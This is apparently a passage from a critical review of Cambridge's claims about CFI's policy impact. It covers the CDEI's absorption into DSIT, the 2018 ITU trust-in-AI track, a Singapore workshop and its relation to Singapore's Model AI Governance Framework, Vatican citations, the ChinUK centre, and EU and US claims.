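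The unit lasted less than a year after its renaming. In January 2025, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2025) announced that DSIT would merge the unit's work into an expanded Government Digital Service and a new AI Opportunities Unit. When an MP later asked where its functions had gone, the minister Ian Murray answered on 20 October 2025 that they were now "embedded across DSIT" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The staff who worked on algorithmic transparency and the responsible use of AI in the public sector had joined the Government Digital Service, alongside a data ethics team from another former office. As of 2026, the body that Cambridge says CFI helped to create no longer exists as a separate organisation, though parts of its work continue.

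## Work with the United Nations, Singapore and other bodies abroad

The evidence that CFI influenced policy abroad is weaker than the evidence on the CDEI. In its REF case study, the University of Cambridge notes that more than 30 national and international AI strategies had appeared in five years, and claims that CFI contributed to drafting several of them. It gives three examples: a workshop in Singapore, a United Nations summit and two footnotes in an article by a Vatican working group. Only the workshop appears connected to a government's AI policy document.

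### The United Nations summit

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, held its second AI for Good summit in Geneva from 15 to 17 May 2018. The organisers wanted projects that could start within months, and they gave the middle day to four parallel tracks on satellites, health, smart cities and trust in AI. The official programme, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2018), lists Price, Cave and the IBM researcher Francesca Rossi as leaders of the trust track, with Claire Craig of the Royal Society as co-chair. *UN Conference* (2018), published by the sister centre CSER, credits "a joint CSER/CFI team".

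Price explained the plan at the opening session, transcribed in ITU's *Trust in AI* (2018). He said that people affected by AI need good reason to trust its developers, that developers need to trust one another across national, commercial and academic borders, and that the systems themselves have to deserve trust. The team had prepared three projects on each theme.

| Theme | Project | Presenters |
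|---|---|---|
| People affected by AI | Trust in AI for mental healthcare | Becky Inkster (Cambridge), Rafael Calvo (Sydney) |
| People affected by AI | A poultry app for East African farmers | Ezinne Nwankwo (CFI) |
| People affected by AI | Automation and social stability in developing countries | Irakli Beridze (UN crime and justice research institute) |
| Developers | Trust in AI across cultures | Liu Zhe (Peking University) |
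| Developers | Stories about AI around the world | Kanta Dihal (CFI), Toshie Takahashi (Waseda) |
| Developers | How countries regulate self-driving cars | David Danks (Carnegie Mellon), Aimee van Wynsberghe (Foundation for Responsible Robotics) |
| Trustworthy systems | The gap between policymakers and technical experts | Jess Whittlestone (CFI) |
| Trustworthy systems | A store of more diverse datasets | Rumman Chowdhury (Accenture), Sebastian Vollmer (Alan Turing Institute) |
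| Trustworthy systems | What "fairness" means in different cultures | Krishna Gummadi (Max Planck Institute), Adrian Weller (Alan Turing Institute) |

Some proposals were much closer to practice than others. Inkster wanted an app that would help a patient and a care professional choose local activities as part of treatment. The first steps were a round table at a summer conference and then a review of where patients' trust had broken down. According to Digital Watch's *Building trust for beneficial AI* (2018), Whittlestone argued that governments have to anticipate problems with AI more than they do in other areas of science and technology, without falling for the hype.

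Price hoped that all nine projects would produce concrete results by the next year's summit. On the last day, according to ITU's *Ideas for Impact* (2018), the leaders launched TrustFactory.ai, an "incubator" meant to find and support more projects of the same kind. Price explained that the nine had come from the team's own networks, which seemed to give only a narrow view of something much larger. TrustFactory would invite ideas from around the world, and a panel of experts would award small grants to the best. Rossi asked institutions in the audience to contribute expertise and resources.

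There seems to be little public record of TrustFactory after 2018. The plan depended on finding more partners, which may have been its weakness. The health track proposed a focus group, an existing ITU format for joint work on a new topic. It also needed a sponsor, but ITU would supply the secretariat and the World Health Organization had already backed the idea.

Research continued on at least two of the nine subjects. In September 2018 CFI's researchers discussed AI and culture with academics, artists and people from industry at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, at an event which NTU announced in *AI Narratives in Singapore* (2018). Price and Liu Zhe moderated a discussion of trust in AI at Peking University in 2019. These events show that the researchers kept working together, but not that a UN agency adopted their ideas.

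The University of Cambridge nonetheless claims that CFI's research "set the agenda for discussion among all UN stakeholders in AI policy debate". Its evidence is a web page that names the leaders of the track. The page proves that they led it but doesn't show what effect they had on the people who came.

The summit programme casts doubt on the word "all". It lists ten UN bodies for the trust track, including UNESCO and the UN Development Programme, but the World Health Organization, UNICEF and the World Food Programme appear only under other tracks. The four tracks ran at the same time, so delegates working on health or satellites were mostly in other rooms. They could hear the trust team's short presentations to the whole summit on the first and last days, but these would hardly have set their agenda, even if they gave them some exposure to CFI's ideas. Cave told the final session that over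 100 people had attended the trust track. It would be fairer to say that CFI and its partners chose the questions those people discussed for a day.

The summit in Geneva gave CFI a chance to build its reputation. The slides for its project on stories, *Global AI Narratives*, quoted the House of Lords AI committee, which less than a month earlier had named CFI among "excellent" examples of collaboration between AI specialists and other academics.

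Some people connected with CFI have also advised international bodies in other capacities. Danit Gal was technology adviser to the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation while an associate fellow of CFI. Without evidence that the centre arranged or contributed to that work, it should be credited to Gal. The same applies to any work abroad that Rachel Adams, now CFI's executive director, has done for the Global Centre on AI Governance.

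### Singapore

The Centre for Strategic Futures, a unit in the Singapore Prime Minister's Office that studies long-term risks and opportunities, held a workshop on risk and AI with CFI and CSER from 5 to 7 September 2018. The University of Cambridge says the workshop helped Singapore's policymakers to "navigate" a governance system introduced that year. It cites a statement from the Prime Minister's Office for this, the only one of the five testimonials in the case study that it does not quote. The university also says the workshop "played a role" in developing Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, but gives no separate source for that claim.

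The Personal Data Protection Commission's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) is voluntary guidance for companies. The regulator asks a company to estimate how likely an automated decision is to harm someone and how serious the harm would be, and then to decide how much human control the decision needs. An online shop can let software recommend food without supervision, because a poor suggestion does little damage and the customer decides what to buy. A doctor who uses AI to suggest possible diagnoses should still make the final diagnosis. The guidance also covers data quality, explanations for customers and responsibility within the company.

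The Framework does not name CFI. The Commission thanks 19 companies and industry groups for their comments, including Facebook, IBM and several banks. It also mentions consulting academics but does not name them, so CFI's researchers could have been among them. The list of acknowledgements in the second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), is twice as long but does not include CFI either. When Singapore released the first edition at Davos, it named the World Economic Forum as its partner, according to IMDA's *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019).

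The Commission issued a discussion paper in June 2018, three months before the workshop. It adapted that paper into the Framework, which it published in January 2019, four months after the workshop. The workshop could therefore have affected the revision, but it can't have started the project.

Comparing the workshop's ideas with the Framework's text is a better test. *A Shared Fate* (Kong, Harjani and Lim, 2019), an account of the discussions by three members of the Centre for Strategic Futures, reports the view that guidance on AI ethics should be simple, fit companies' existing ways of managing risk and rely largely on self-regulation. This is close to the Framework, in which the Commission tells companies to build ethical principles into their existing governance structures. This similarity is the best evidence for Cambridge's claim, but Singapore's own officials took part in the workshop,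 so the idea may have come from them. The account also appeared in December 2019, almost a year after the Framework, which it mentions without suggesting that the workshop had contributed to it.

Other ideas from the workshop did not make it into the Framework. Kong and colleagues record a warning that scoring risks by likelihood and impact can fail for events without precedent, such as a terrorist attack in a country that has not recently had one. The Framework relies on this method, although it is better suited to loans and shopping recommendations than to national emergencies. The Commission also explicitly excluded the risk that a cyberattack might cause catastrophic failure at a company heavily dependent on AI. That kind of extreme risk was closer to the Cambridge centres' interests than much of what the Framework covers.

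CFI's research is easier to trace in what the account says about an international "race" in AI. In a prize-winning paper of 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued that talk of such a race could lead to less responsible development. Kong and colleagues list the same danger among the workshop's lessons, saying that such talk may encourage developers to cut corners on safety and countries to see competitors as enemies. They don't say who raised it, but two of the three organisers were the centres where Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked. So CFI probably helped to bring the argument to Singapore's officials, though the argument had little bearing on a guide for companies.

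The workshop was the first event the Singapore unit had organised with the Cambridge centres, and its staff valued the new contacts. CSER also had a part in the relationship. Its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020) lists the Singapore government among the decision-makers CSER had recently engaged. CFI may have had a small part in the Framework, but the public record doesn't establish one.

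### The Vatican

Cambridge's third example is a pair of citations. In May 2020 a working group brought together by the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's institute for bioethics, published an article on the Catholic Church and AI in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Two of its 23 references are papers by CFI researchers. Cave wrote one with Dorian Peters and Rafael Calvo, who had presented the mental healthcare project in Geneva, and Marta Halina and Henry Shevlin wrote the other.

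The University of Cambridge connects these citations with the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement of principles that the Academy's president signed with Microsoft, IBM, the head of the UN's food agency and an Italian minister. But the article came out more than two months after the signing, which the Salesian Pontifical University's *Contributions from the Catholic Church to ethical reflections in the digital era* dates to 28 February 2020. The citations show that the article's authors knew CFI's work, but not that CFI helped to write the Rome Call. An article in a scientific journal also does not commit the Vatican to anything.

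### The joint centre in China

On 4 November 2019, Price, of CFI, and Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, opened the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance (ChinUK) in Beijing. According to its launch notice (ChinUK, 2019), the centre was meant to support exchanges between scholars in the two countries. Price argued that China would be a leader in AI and that its voice would matter as much as any other in discussions of the technology's effects. The British embassy's head of digital policy and the deputy director of an AI research centre at China's science ministry attended.

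The University of Cambridge claims that the joint centre's success persuaded the Nuffield Foundation to put resources into similar collaborations between Britain and China, but not that the centre changed either government's policy. As evidence, the university cites the testimonial from Tim Gardam, the foundation's chief executive, though it does not quote the relevant part. Gardam would have known why the foundation spent its money, but the case study stops about a year after the launch, which was early to call the centre a success.

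Most of the activities ChinUK lists are academic: workshops, talks, a series of translations and a 2020 paper on the obstacles to cooperation between cultures. The activity closest to government was a 2020 policy dialogue on AI between the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to which Price and Zeng both contributed. Zeng also had unusually good access to policymakers. The profile *Yi Zeng* on CFI's website lists seats on China's national committee for AI governance and on a UNESCO group of experts on AI ethics. CFI's ideas could have reached Chinese and international policy through Zeng, but ChinUK's list does not show whether any did.

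Ó hÉigeartaigh succeeded Price as the joint centre's British co-director, but the centre is probably no longer active. The latest activities on its website date from 2021. CFI's profile still described Zeng as co-director in July 2024, but two other biographies don't mention the joint centre. One is the Singapore Conference on AI's short *Yi Zeng* (2025), and the other is Responsible AI UK's fuller *Professor Yi Zeng*, which lists about a dozen other posts. People drop old posts from their biographies for many reasons, so these omissions don't prove that the centre has closed.

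### The European Union and the United States

The University of Cambridge's claim that CFI contributed to American and EU strategies appears only in the summary of its case study. The university doesn't name the strategies, and none of the case study's 12 sources comes from the US government or an EU institution. The university repeats the claim on its public web page, but the example it gives there is the UN summit in Geneva.

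That summary may refer to the European and American work that Cambridge describes in its case study on CSER. If so, the claim could be fair for the two centres together, but readers can't check it from CFI's own case study.

As with the CDEI, dates would matter. The Commission consulted the public on its White Paper on AI in 2020, the year before it proposed the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Advice sent to that consultation would have arrived in time to affect the proposal. To show that it did, Cambridge would need to identify something in the proposal that matched its advice and that no other respondent had requested.

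CFI later began a project on AI and values with the University of Bonn, funded by the German foundation Stiftung Mercator. One partner, Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, brings officials and researchers together, which gave the project a ready way to reach policymakers. The project began while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the Act but after the Commission had published its draft, so it could influence only later amendments or the way authorities apply the law.
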